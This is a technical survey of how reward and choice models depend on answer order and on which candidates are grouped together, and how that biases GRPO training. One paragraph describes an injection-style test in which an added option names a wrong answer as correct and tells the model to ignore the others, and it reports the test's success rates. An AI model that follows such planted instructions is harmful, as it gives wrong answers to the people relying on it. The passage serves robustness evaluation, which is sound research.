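### Adding an irrelevant option

For the group test, Teng and colleagues added an option from another question in the same dataset to the list. They then rescaled the original options' probabilities to add up to 1 and measured how much probability had moved among them. Under IIA, the rescaled probabilities should be the same as before the option was added.

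They also ran a harsher test that imitates an adversary. For each question, they tried ten irrelevant options and counted the question as steered if any of them changed which original option the model chose. The table gives Gemma's result first and Qwen's second, each averaged over the five test sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a shuffle | Probability moved | Questions steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
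| Letters, shuffled training | 80.4%, 77.9% | 7.1%, 7.4% | 3.8, 4.0 points | 11.7%, 11.6% |
| Letters, averaged over rotations | 81.0%, 77.9% | 2.3%, 3.0% | 1.9, 1.7 points | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Letters, options sorted by text | 81.1%, 78.7% | 0%, 0% | 3.4, 3.5 points | 7.6%, 6.2% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 48.1%, 50.9% | 0%, 0% | 9.8, 9.2 points | 34.1%, 28.6% |
| Set-LLM | 75.5%, 72.1% | 0%, 0% | 3.4, 3.8 points | 11.2%, 15.7% |
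| Prism-1 | 79.5%, 78.0% | 0%, 0% | 0, 0 points | 0%, 0% |

Averaging over rotations reduced dependence on the group but did not remove it, as expected from the mathematics. Sorting removed sensitivity to order but left most of the probability shift.

The steering rates have different causes in different models. Adding an option at the start or middle of a lettered list moves the options after it to new slots and letters. When the added option came last, so that no other option moved, the letter-based models changed their choice among the original options 2% to 3% of the time. Much of their apparent group dependence was therefore order dependence. Set-LLM has no slots, so its steering rates of 11.2% and 15.7% come entirely from the content of the added option.

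Adding a single option changed the choice less often than these worst cases imply. Under shuffled training, it moved 3.3% of Gemma's answers and 2.7% of Qwen's to a different original option.

Random variation matters more for commercial models. Jev, the hosted decision model from the earlier IIA test, had a steering rate of 10.9%, but the rate was 5.1% even when the researchers sent it identical copies of each question and scored them the same way. Mercury Decide, another hosted model, had a steering rate of 16.0% and only 1.5% with identical copies, so its group dependence is much clearer.

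Teng and colleagues also added an option that named a wrong option as the correct answer and told the model to ignore the rest. With the most effective wording and position, this moved 23.1% of the letter-based Gemma model's answers to the named option, compared with 22.7% for Set-LLM and 54.8% for Set-Based Prompting, so order invariance alone gave no protection. Prism-1's choice among the original options never changed, because text in one option cannot affect another's score. Such text could still raise the score of its own option, and instructions in the prompt could affect every score.

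### The cost in accuracy

Prism-1 was 0.9 points less accurate than the trained letter-based baseline on Gemma and 0.1 points more accurate on Qwen. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The baseline was right in both the original and a shuffled order on 77.8% of questions with Gemma and 74.3% with Qwen. Prism-1's accuracy is the same in every order, so it beats the baseline on this measure by 1.6 and 3.7 points. Only averaging over rotations performed comparably, at 80.5% and 76.6%, but it needed one pass per option.

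A headline task shows that a fixed order can exaggerate the benefit of comparison. The models predicted which of two headlines drew more clicks. In the original order, the baseline led Prism-1 by 11 points on Gemma and 6 on Qwen. Swapping the headlines changed 22% of the baseline's answers on Gemma and 30% on Qwen, and its lead disappeared when answers counted only if they were right in both orders.

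Prism-1 trailed by 3.6 and 4.1 points on JevBench, the only test set with no counterpart in its training data. These estimates are rough because JevBench has only 139 questions. Still, they suggest that Prism-1's scoring method, which has to be learned through fine-tuning, may carry over to new tasks less well than choosing a letter, which language models can already do.

One source of test questions covers 12 domains, of which response preference is the closest to reward modelling. When only answers that were right in both orders are counted, Prism-1 was no more than 2.3 points behind the baseline in any domain. This is encouraging for reward models, but each domain has only about 100 questions, and the questions in most of the other domains ask for a category, a tool or an element of a web page.

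### Letting the options interact again

Teng and colleagues also tried to restore comparison to Prism-1 by letting the options attend to each other, but this lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on Gemma and 2.9 on Qwen.

This result doesn't show that comparison is harmful, because the change also made attention run in both directions, and these language models were trained with left-to-right attention. Before fine-tuning, a design with two-way attention got 23% accuracy on validation questions with Gemma and 20% with Qwen. Isolated left-to-right blocks, with the question repeated after each option, reached 68% with both.

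Two gentler changes avoid that problem:

- **A gated channel.** Each option could also attend to the last token of every other option, through a gate that started closed. Training opened the gates to only 4% of full strength on average, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points on both models. An irrelevant option nevertheless changed the choice among the originals in 0.7% and 1.0% of cases.
- **A comparison layer.** A small extra layer read the final representations of all the options and adjusted their scores. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 0.7 points. But adding an irrelevant option never changed which original option won, so the researchers attribute the gain to the layer's extra capacity and not to comparison.

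Gains of this size are within the variation between training runs. Adding eight full stops after each option, which involves no comparison, raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Gemma and lowered it by 0.7 on Qwen.

These results are good evidence that comparison adds little when each option can be judged on its own, but weaker evidence that the same is true of reward models, which often have to choose between two long answers with similar strengths. Comparing those answers can reveal an error that the model would otherwise miss, as in the prime-number example.

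### The case for reading candidates together

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence in favour of joint reward models. They trained models to judge answers about images and videos, starting from two vision-language models. For each starting model, they compared a joint model with one that scores every answer separately. They report training all the models on the same 73,000 examples.

Four of the test sets contain pairs, and the other two ask for the best of four answers.

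| Test set | Answers | Molmo2-4B, joint | Molmo2-4B, separate | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 2 | 62.1% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 2 | 73.8% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 2 | 88.8% | 64.7% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| VideoRewardBench | 2 | 64.3% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 4 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 49.6% |
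| MR²Bench-Video | 4 | 47.1% | 37.6% | 47.5% | 40.6% |
| Average | | 64.8% | 54.0% | 65.1% | 63.0% |

With Molmo2, the joint model did better on every test. With Qwen3-VL, it did better by 7 to 9 points on the two sets with four answers and on the video pairs, but did worse on all three sets of image pairs. The advantage on groups of four appeared with both starting models, as one would expect if comparison helps more when there are more answers to compare.

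The large gap on Molmo2 probably overstates the benefit, because training appears to have worked poorly for the separate version. That version averaged 54.0%, while Molmo2-4B without any reward training averaged 59.7% on the same tests when prompted to compare pairs. In the Qwen3-VL comparison, the joint model's scores match those of the paper's main Qwen model on five of the six tests, which leaves some doubt about whether both versions used the smaller training set.

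The two kinds of model also had different losses. The separate models used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs. The joint models used cross-entropy over the whole group:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i}}$$

Cross-entropy and the Plackett-Luce loss are identical for two answers, but for larger groups cross-entropy compares the best answer with all the others at once and ignores the order of the rest. Replacing cross-entropy with the Plackett-Luce loss in the joint Molmo2 model lowered average accuracy from 64.8% to 63.8%. The experiment did not test cross-entropy in a model that scores each answer separately, although Prism-1 uses that combination.

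Order is another uncontrolled factor. In the joint model, later answers attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, and Yang and colleagues report no version trained without shuffling. Their accuracy figures therefore do not show how much the joint model depends on order or how much shuffling helps.

Scoring four answers about a video jointly took about a quarter as long as scoring them in four separate passes. This speedup is a reason to score all the answers in one pass, but it doesn't justify letting them attend to each other, because isolated-candidate attention also processes the prompt only once.

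The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same reward model twice on the same groups with the same cross-entropy loss, once with ordinary attention and once with each candidate isolated from the others. Any difference in accuracy would then come from reading the candidates together.

Reading more answers at once helps some models but hurts others. Yang and colleagues had several existing judges pick the best of four answers, both directly and by comparing all six pairs and counting wins. On the image test, choosing directly raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 60.8% to 67.5% but lowered InternVL3-78B's from 65.0% to 52.1%. R1-Reward, a reward model built to compare pairs, fell from 58.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5 barely changed, at 87.1% and 87.5%. A judge that works well on pairs may therefore need training on larger groups to benefit from them.

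### Joint scores as rewards

Yang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO. Molmo2-4B wrote four answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The researchers tried several configurations for the separate reward model and reported the best.

| Test of open-ended answers | Before GRPO | Joint rewards | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
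| WildVision, win rate | 54.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench, score | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal, score from 0 to 6 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

Joint rewards produced the larger improvement on all three tests. The language model also kept its performance on 24 standard image and video tests. The researchers argue that scoring the answers together gives GRPO a more informative signal, because the reward model compares them directly.

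The result fits that explanation but cannot confirm it, because the joint Molmo2 reward model was also much more accurate. A more accurate separate model might have given the same improvement. The researchers also point out that the joint model's reward rose steadily during training while the separate model's stayed flat. But each curve uses the reward model's own scores, so the tests in the table are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 graded all three tests.

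### Training a pointwise judge from comparisons

Ordinary pointwise reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, but they process each answer separately. IRPM, from Song and colleagues, extends this approach to a judge that writes critiques.

The same judge can give the same answer different scores in different runs, and IRPM uses this variation as its training signal. For each pair in the preference data, the judge writes several critiques of the preferred answer and, separately, several of the rejected one, ending each with a score. A critique of the preferred answer gets a higher reward if its score is above the rejected answer's scores, and a critique of the rejected answer gets a higher reward if its score is below the preferred answer's scores.

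Suppose the judge scores the preferred answer 8 and 6 in two runs, and the rejected answer 7 and 5. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of comparisons that come out correctly:

| Critique | Score | Correct comparisons | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, first run | 8 | beats 7 and 5 | 1 |
| Preferred answer, second run | 6 | beats 5 only | 0.5 |
| Rejected answer, first run | 7 | loses to 8 only | 0.5 |
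| Rejected answer, second run | 5 | loses to 8 and 6 | 1 |

GRPO then compares critiques of the same answer, making those that led to scores of 8 and 5 more likely and those that led to 6 and 7 less likely. A softer version replaces each win or loss with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, so the size of the score difference also counts.

At scoring time, the judge reads the prompt and one answer, so no rival can affect the score.

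Song and colleagues trained IRPM on about 21,000 human comparisons. They had removed pairs where annotators saw little or no difference, so the training data included fewer pairs that were hard to tell apart. They report that IRPM scored 2.8% higher on average than earlier pointwise judges on three tests, and came close to the best judges that compare pairs.

The judge samples a new critique each time, so two runs can still rank the same answers differently. Averaging the scores from several critiques reduces this variation but takes more computation.

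## What happens when the rewards train another model

If a reward model's scores depend on the order of the answers or on which answers are grouped together, a developer who uses it to pick the best answer will sometimes pick the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, this dependence changes what a language model learns to write. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and turns their scores into advantages, so an answer's position and the other answers in its group can determine whether training makes it more or less likely.

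### How slots and groups change an advantage

Suppose four answers deserve scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a joint reward model adds 0.85 to whichever answer comes first. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean. The mean should be 1, so an answer that deserves a 1 should have an advantage of 0. If that answer comes first, it scores 1.85 against a mean of 1.21, so its advantage is +0.64. If another answer comes first, its advantage is −0.21.

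If the order is random, each of four answers comes first a quarter of the time, and the errors from a constant slot bonus cancel out on average. The bonus then adds noise to training but doesn't favour any kind of answer. The errors don't cancel if the order depends on content. For example, if a program lists the answers from shortest to longest, a bonus for the first slot always goes to the shortest answer, and the language model learns to write short answers. Rebalancing the reward model's verdicts during its own training, as in *Writing-Zero*, is meant to correct the bonus itself.

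Group dependence has two sources:

- **The reward reads the group.** A joint reward model can give the same answer a different score when the other answers change.
- **The algorithm subtracts the group's mean.** An answer with a fixed score of 7 has an advantage of +2 in a group with a mean of 5, and −1 in a group with a mean of 8.

An invariant reward model removes only the first source. On its own, the second is mostly harmless. Write $r$ for an answer's score, $\bar r$ for the mean of the whole group of $K$ answers, and $m$ for the mean of the other $K-1$. Then

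$$r - \bar{r} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(r - m)$$

With a pointwise reward model, $m$ doesn't depend on the answer in question. Over many groups, it averages out to the language model's typical score on that prompt. Subtracting this typical score from every answer's score makes the updates less noisy without changing which answers training favours. If the result is also divided by the standard deviation, this is only approximately true.

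### Redrawing the group around one answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, examined the first source by fixing one answer and redrawing the rest of its group. Their rewards are self-generated and don't come from a trained reward model. In the simplest version, a language model answers a maths question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common final answer and 0 if it doesn't, so its reward depends on the other answers in the group.

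The researchers took one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and placed each in 100 groups, with 15 newly sampled answers in every group. They did this for five questions and four ways of generating the reward. The same answer often had a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in another. With the true answer key, the advantage varied in size but was never negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one. The paper plots the spread but doesn't report numbers for it.

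To see how large the effect can be, suppose 40% of the model's answers to a question are correct and the other 60% all make the same mistake. In groups of 16, with ties broken at random, a correct answer earns the reward in about 30% of groups and an incorrect one in about 85%.

The proposed remedy applies the idea of subgroup resampling to rewards:

1. Sample 16 answers for training and 16 spare ones, which makes a pool of 32.
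2. For each training answer, draw up to 10,000 different sets of 15 companions from the other 31 answers.
3. Hold the vote in every group, and record how often the answer earns the reward.
4. Draw a reward of 0 or 1 for each answer with that probability, compute GRPO's advantages, and average them over all possible draws.
5. Multiply all the advantages in the batch by the same factor, because averaging shrinks them. The factor stayed between 1.15 and 1.35.

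The table compares this method with ordinary voting in a single group. Both sampled 32 answers per prompt. The scores are averages over eight tests of maths, science, general knowledge and coding.

| Base model | One group | Averaged over groups | True answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.4% | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5% | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 25.2% | 27.4% |

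Averaging over groups raised the score by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Training also became more repeatable, with the standard deviation falling from 0.69 to 0.48 points over five runs of Qwen3-8B that differed only in the random sampling of answers.

Averaging can't correct a majority that is usually wrong. In the example above, it gives the correct answer an average reward of 0.30 and the incorrect one 0.85, so training still favours the mistake. But averaging also makes updates smaller on questions where either answer could win the vote, which may give correct but rare answers more time to become common. The calibration results fit this explanation. Rescaling each question separately, which removes this effect, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 37.1% to 35.3%. With no rescaling, the score was 35.6%.

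The method adds little computation because the votes reuse answers that already exist. A joint reward model would need a new pass for every group, so 10,000 groups per answer would be impractical. A developer could instead score each answer in a few groups, much as GroupRank averaged its passage scores over a few random groupings.

### When subtracting the mean changes the goal

The two sources do more harm together than the second does alone. If the reward for each answer depends on the other answers in the group, an answer can change the others' scores, and therefore the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own score. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out the consequence in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

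For an answer $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be its expected reward, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the expected total reward of the other answers when $y$ is in the group. Averaged over groups, training favours answers with a high value of

$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)$$

The value of $\alpha$ depends on the method:

- **To maximise the group's average reward, $\alpha$ must be 1.** An answer's effect on the others counts as much as its own reward.
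- **Without a group mean, $\alpha$ is 0.** Only the answer's own reward counts.
- **In GRPO, $\alpha$ is $-1/(K-1)$.** The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the other $K-1$ answers, which is their total divided by $K-1$.

Because of the minus sign, an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the others. For a pointwise reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every answer, so all three values of $\alpha$ give the same result. As the group grows, GRPO's $\alpha$ approaches 0 but never becomes positive.

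Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reward for answers that are both good and different from each other:

$$r = q\,(1 + 2d)$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality and $d$ is its average distance from the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two answers each have quality 0.8. Each gets a reward of 2.4 if they are completely different and 0.8 if they are identical. The reward is three times as high in the first case, but in both cases the two rewards equal their group mean, so every advantage is zero and GRPO with groups of two gets no training signal from the difference.

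If two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one's advantage is 0.1 when their content is identical and 0.3 when it is completely different. The diversity bonus therefore pushes the language model harder towards its single best answer, which is the opposite of what the bonus is for.

### The corrected estimator

Team-GRPO, the correction that Gao and colleagues propose, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group. Let $R(G)$ be the total reward of the group and $R(G \setminus y)$ the total after removing $y$ and recalculating the other rewards. The advantage is

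$$A(y) = R(G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(G \setminus y)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $y$, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the goal.

Suppose a group has two copies of one answer and a third answer that is completely different, all of quality 0.8. Each copy has an average distance of 0.5 from the other two answers and earns 1.6, while the different answer earns 2.4. The total reward is 5.6.

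- **Without the different answer,** the two copies earn 0.8 each. Its advantage is 5.6 − 1.5 × 1.6 = +3.2.
- **Without one of the copies,** the remaining pair earns 4.8. The copy's advantage is 5.6 − 1.5 × 4.8 = −1.6.

GRPO gives +0.53 and −0.27. The signs are the same, but GRPO gives the diversity bonus only a quarter of its intended weight relative to quality. With an added bonus for pairwise differences, this fraction is a third for groups of four and three-sevenths for groups of eight, and it is always below half. In groups of two, removing one answer leaves no other answer to measure distance from, so Team-GRPO subtracts an estimate based on the remaining answer and the rest of the batch.

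The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on two tasks. In the first, the model answers survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and its answers should match the spread of opinion there. The error is the squared distance between the distribution of the model's answers and that of the country's. The second task rewards open-ended answers for quality and diversity. For this task, the table gives the number of distinct answers out of ten.

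| Training | Survey error, groups of 2 | Survey error, groups of 8 | Distinct answers, groups of 2 | Distinct answers, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 2.65 | 3.51 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.08 | 4.56 | 4.55 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model worse at the survey task than before training, because the model ended up giving the most popular option for almost every question. Leaving out the group mean gave an error of 0.13. Larger groups reduced GRPO's survey error, but it was still more than twice Team-GRPO's. Dividing by the standard deviation made no useful difference.

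On the open-ended task, with groups of two, GRPO raised the average quality of a single answer from 7.58 to 9.04, while Team-GRPO raised it to only 8.51. A developer who wants one good answer and doesn't care about variety would prefer GRPO's result.

A pointwise reward model produced the quality scores in the open-ended task. All the group dependence came from the formula that combined those scores with distance, so an invariant reward model does not make the full reward invariant if the rest of the reward compares the answers.

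### What the bias means for joint reward models

Gao and colleagues tested rewards for diversity and for matching a distribution, not joint reward models. Their mathematics still covers one common case, where the rewards in a group always add up to the same total, as ranks and win rates do. GRPO then multiplies the reward's effect by $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for groups of two and 1.14 for groups of eight. Gao and colleagues consider this harmless if the ranking is the whole reward, because it only makes the updates larger.

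This effect matters more when the ranking is one part of the reward. *Prioritizing the Best* samples eight answers and adds a ranking reward, which sums to zero, to a correctness reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this formula gives the ranking about 14% more weight than intended.

A bias in a joint model can grow in the same way. Suppose the model gives a bonus of 0.85 to the longest answer in each group. An answer that becomes the longest gains the bonus and another answer loses it, so in a group of two, the gap between the rewards that GRPO compares shifts by twice the bonus. The incentive to write longer answers also persists, because one answer is still the longest however long they all become.

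For a developer who wants to reward each answer's own quality, the right value of $\alpha$ is 0. Gao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for this case too, which compares an answer's score with the scores the others would get if that answer were absent. With a joint reward model, this takes one extra pass for each answer in the group.

The size of the bias in practice is unknown. In *You Only Judge Once*, training with joint rewards still produced a better language model than training with separate rewards, although the joint reward model was also more accurate.

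### Fixed reference answers

Another remedy is to compare every sampled answer with the same set of reference answers. An answer's reward then depends only on the prompt and the answer itself, not on the rest of the group, so subtracting the group mean is harmless again. This is the exception noted in the mathematics of averaging over subsets.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested this with reward models that compare two answers in writing. They based each answer's reward either on how many other answers in its group it beat or on how many reference answers it beat. A fixed language model generated the reference answers in advance.

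If the reward counts wins against eight fixed references, an answer that beats five of them earns 5 in any group. If the reward instead counts wins within a group of eight, the same answer might earn 6 among weak answers and 2 among strong ones.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a language model that reasons before it answers. The baseline compares each answer with a single reference from the current language model and uses the probability that the answer wins.

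| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8% | 7.8% | 48.3 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.6 |
| Wins against fixed references | 39.4% | 11.0% | 58.1 |

Comparing responses with fixed references did slightly better than counting wins within the group on all three tests. With a smaller reward model, it did better on two tests and worse on AlpacaEval 2 (35.8% against 36.4%). Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the stable standard of comparison. The evidence for this is modest, because on AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench both methods gained much more over the baseline than they differed from each other. On Arena-Hard v2, however, the difference between them (2.0 points) was larger than the gain from counting wins within the group (1.2 points).

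Whether comparing answers with references takes less computation than comparing them with each other depends on the size of the group. With eight references, a group of eight answers needs 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of answers needs only 28. A group of 64 answers needs 512 comparisons with the same number of references, and 2,016 for all pairs. Most of the benefit came from the first 8 to 16 references, and results levelled off or fell slightly with 256.

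With fixed references, the reward depends on the references used. If they all share a style, the reward measures how well an answer does against that style. If the language model improves until every answer beats all eight references, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Order effects also remain, because the reward model still reads two answers at a time. Always putting the sampled answer in the same slot at least treats all the sampled answers alike.

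*RankBuffer* deals with outdated references by replacing them during training. For each prompt, it keeps a list of reference answers ranked by quality. A language model judge places each new answer on this list without reading the other new answers. Only answers that land between the same two references are compared directly with each other. New answers that are better or worse than all the references can join the list, and references that no longer separate any answers are removed.

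If two answers have different places on the list, their order doesn't depend on the rest of the group. Group-composition invariance requires only that this order stay the same, so the method comes close to satisfying it. IIA also requires the gap between the two rewards to stay the same, which the method violates. Its last step ranks all eight answers and assigns rewards in equal steps from −1 to 1, so two answers are 0.29 apart if they are neighbours in the ranking and 0.57 apart if another answer ranks between them.

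When the first references came from an existing dataset, updating the list throughout training gave an average score of 57.3 over four tests, compared with 55.0 when the list stayed fixed after the first epoch. When the first references came from the language model itself, the fixed list did better, with 56.5 against 55.3.

The same paper tested both of RRC's methods and found that counting wins within the group worked better than counting wins against references, contrary to most of the results in *RRC*. *RankBuffer* scored about the same as the better method, and its judge processed less than half as many tokens. The evidence that references save computation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve training results.

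### Stability over reruns is not invariance

When the judge in *Prioritizing the Best* assessed the same groups of answers four times, joint ranking cut the variance of the rewards from 0.026 to 0.016.

Some of the reduction in variance may come from how the joint method assigns rewards. It ranks only correct answers, so incorrect answers get a ranking reward of exactly zero, as does a correct answer when it is the only one. If the average includes these constant zeros, they lower the variance without making the judge more consistent.

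More importantly, the variance over reruns is only one part of the total variance of an answer's reward $r$:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid \text{group})\big]}_{\text{reruns of the same group}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{group}]\big)}_{\text{changes of group}}$$

The experiment measured only how much a judge's rankings of the same group vary. A judge that always ranks the same group the same way scores zero, even if its verdict on each answer depends heavily on the other answers in the group.

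The second part can be larger. If a perfect judge ranks eight correct answers without ties, an answer of exactly average quality has a 50% chance of beating each of its seven rivals. Its reward is the share of rivals it beats, minus one half. When the rivals change, this reward has a variance of 0.25/7 = 0.036, more than twice the 0.016 measured over reruns. Because the judge makes no mistakes, all of this variance comes from the change in rivals, which would also affect a fixed score minus the group's mean.

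Researchers could measure both parts by combining the two experiments. They would fix one answer, redraw its rivals many times as Wang, Liu and colleagues did, and judge each group several times. They should also record the raw order of a fixed pair of answers within those groups. An answer's rank inevitably changes when stronger rivals are added, but if the pair's order reverses more often between groups than between reruns of the same group, the judge's comparison of the two answers depends on the group.
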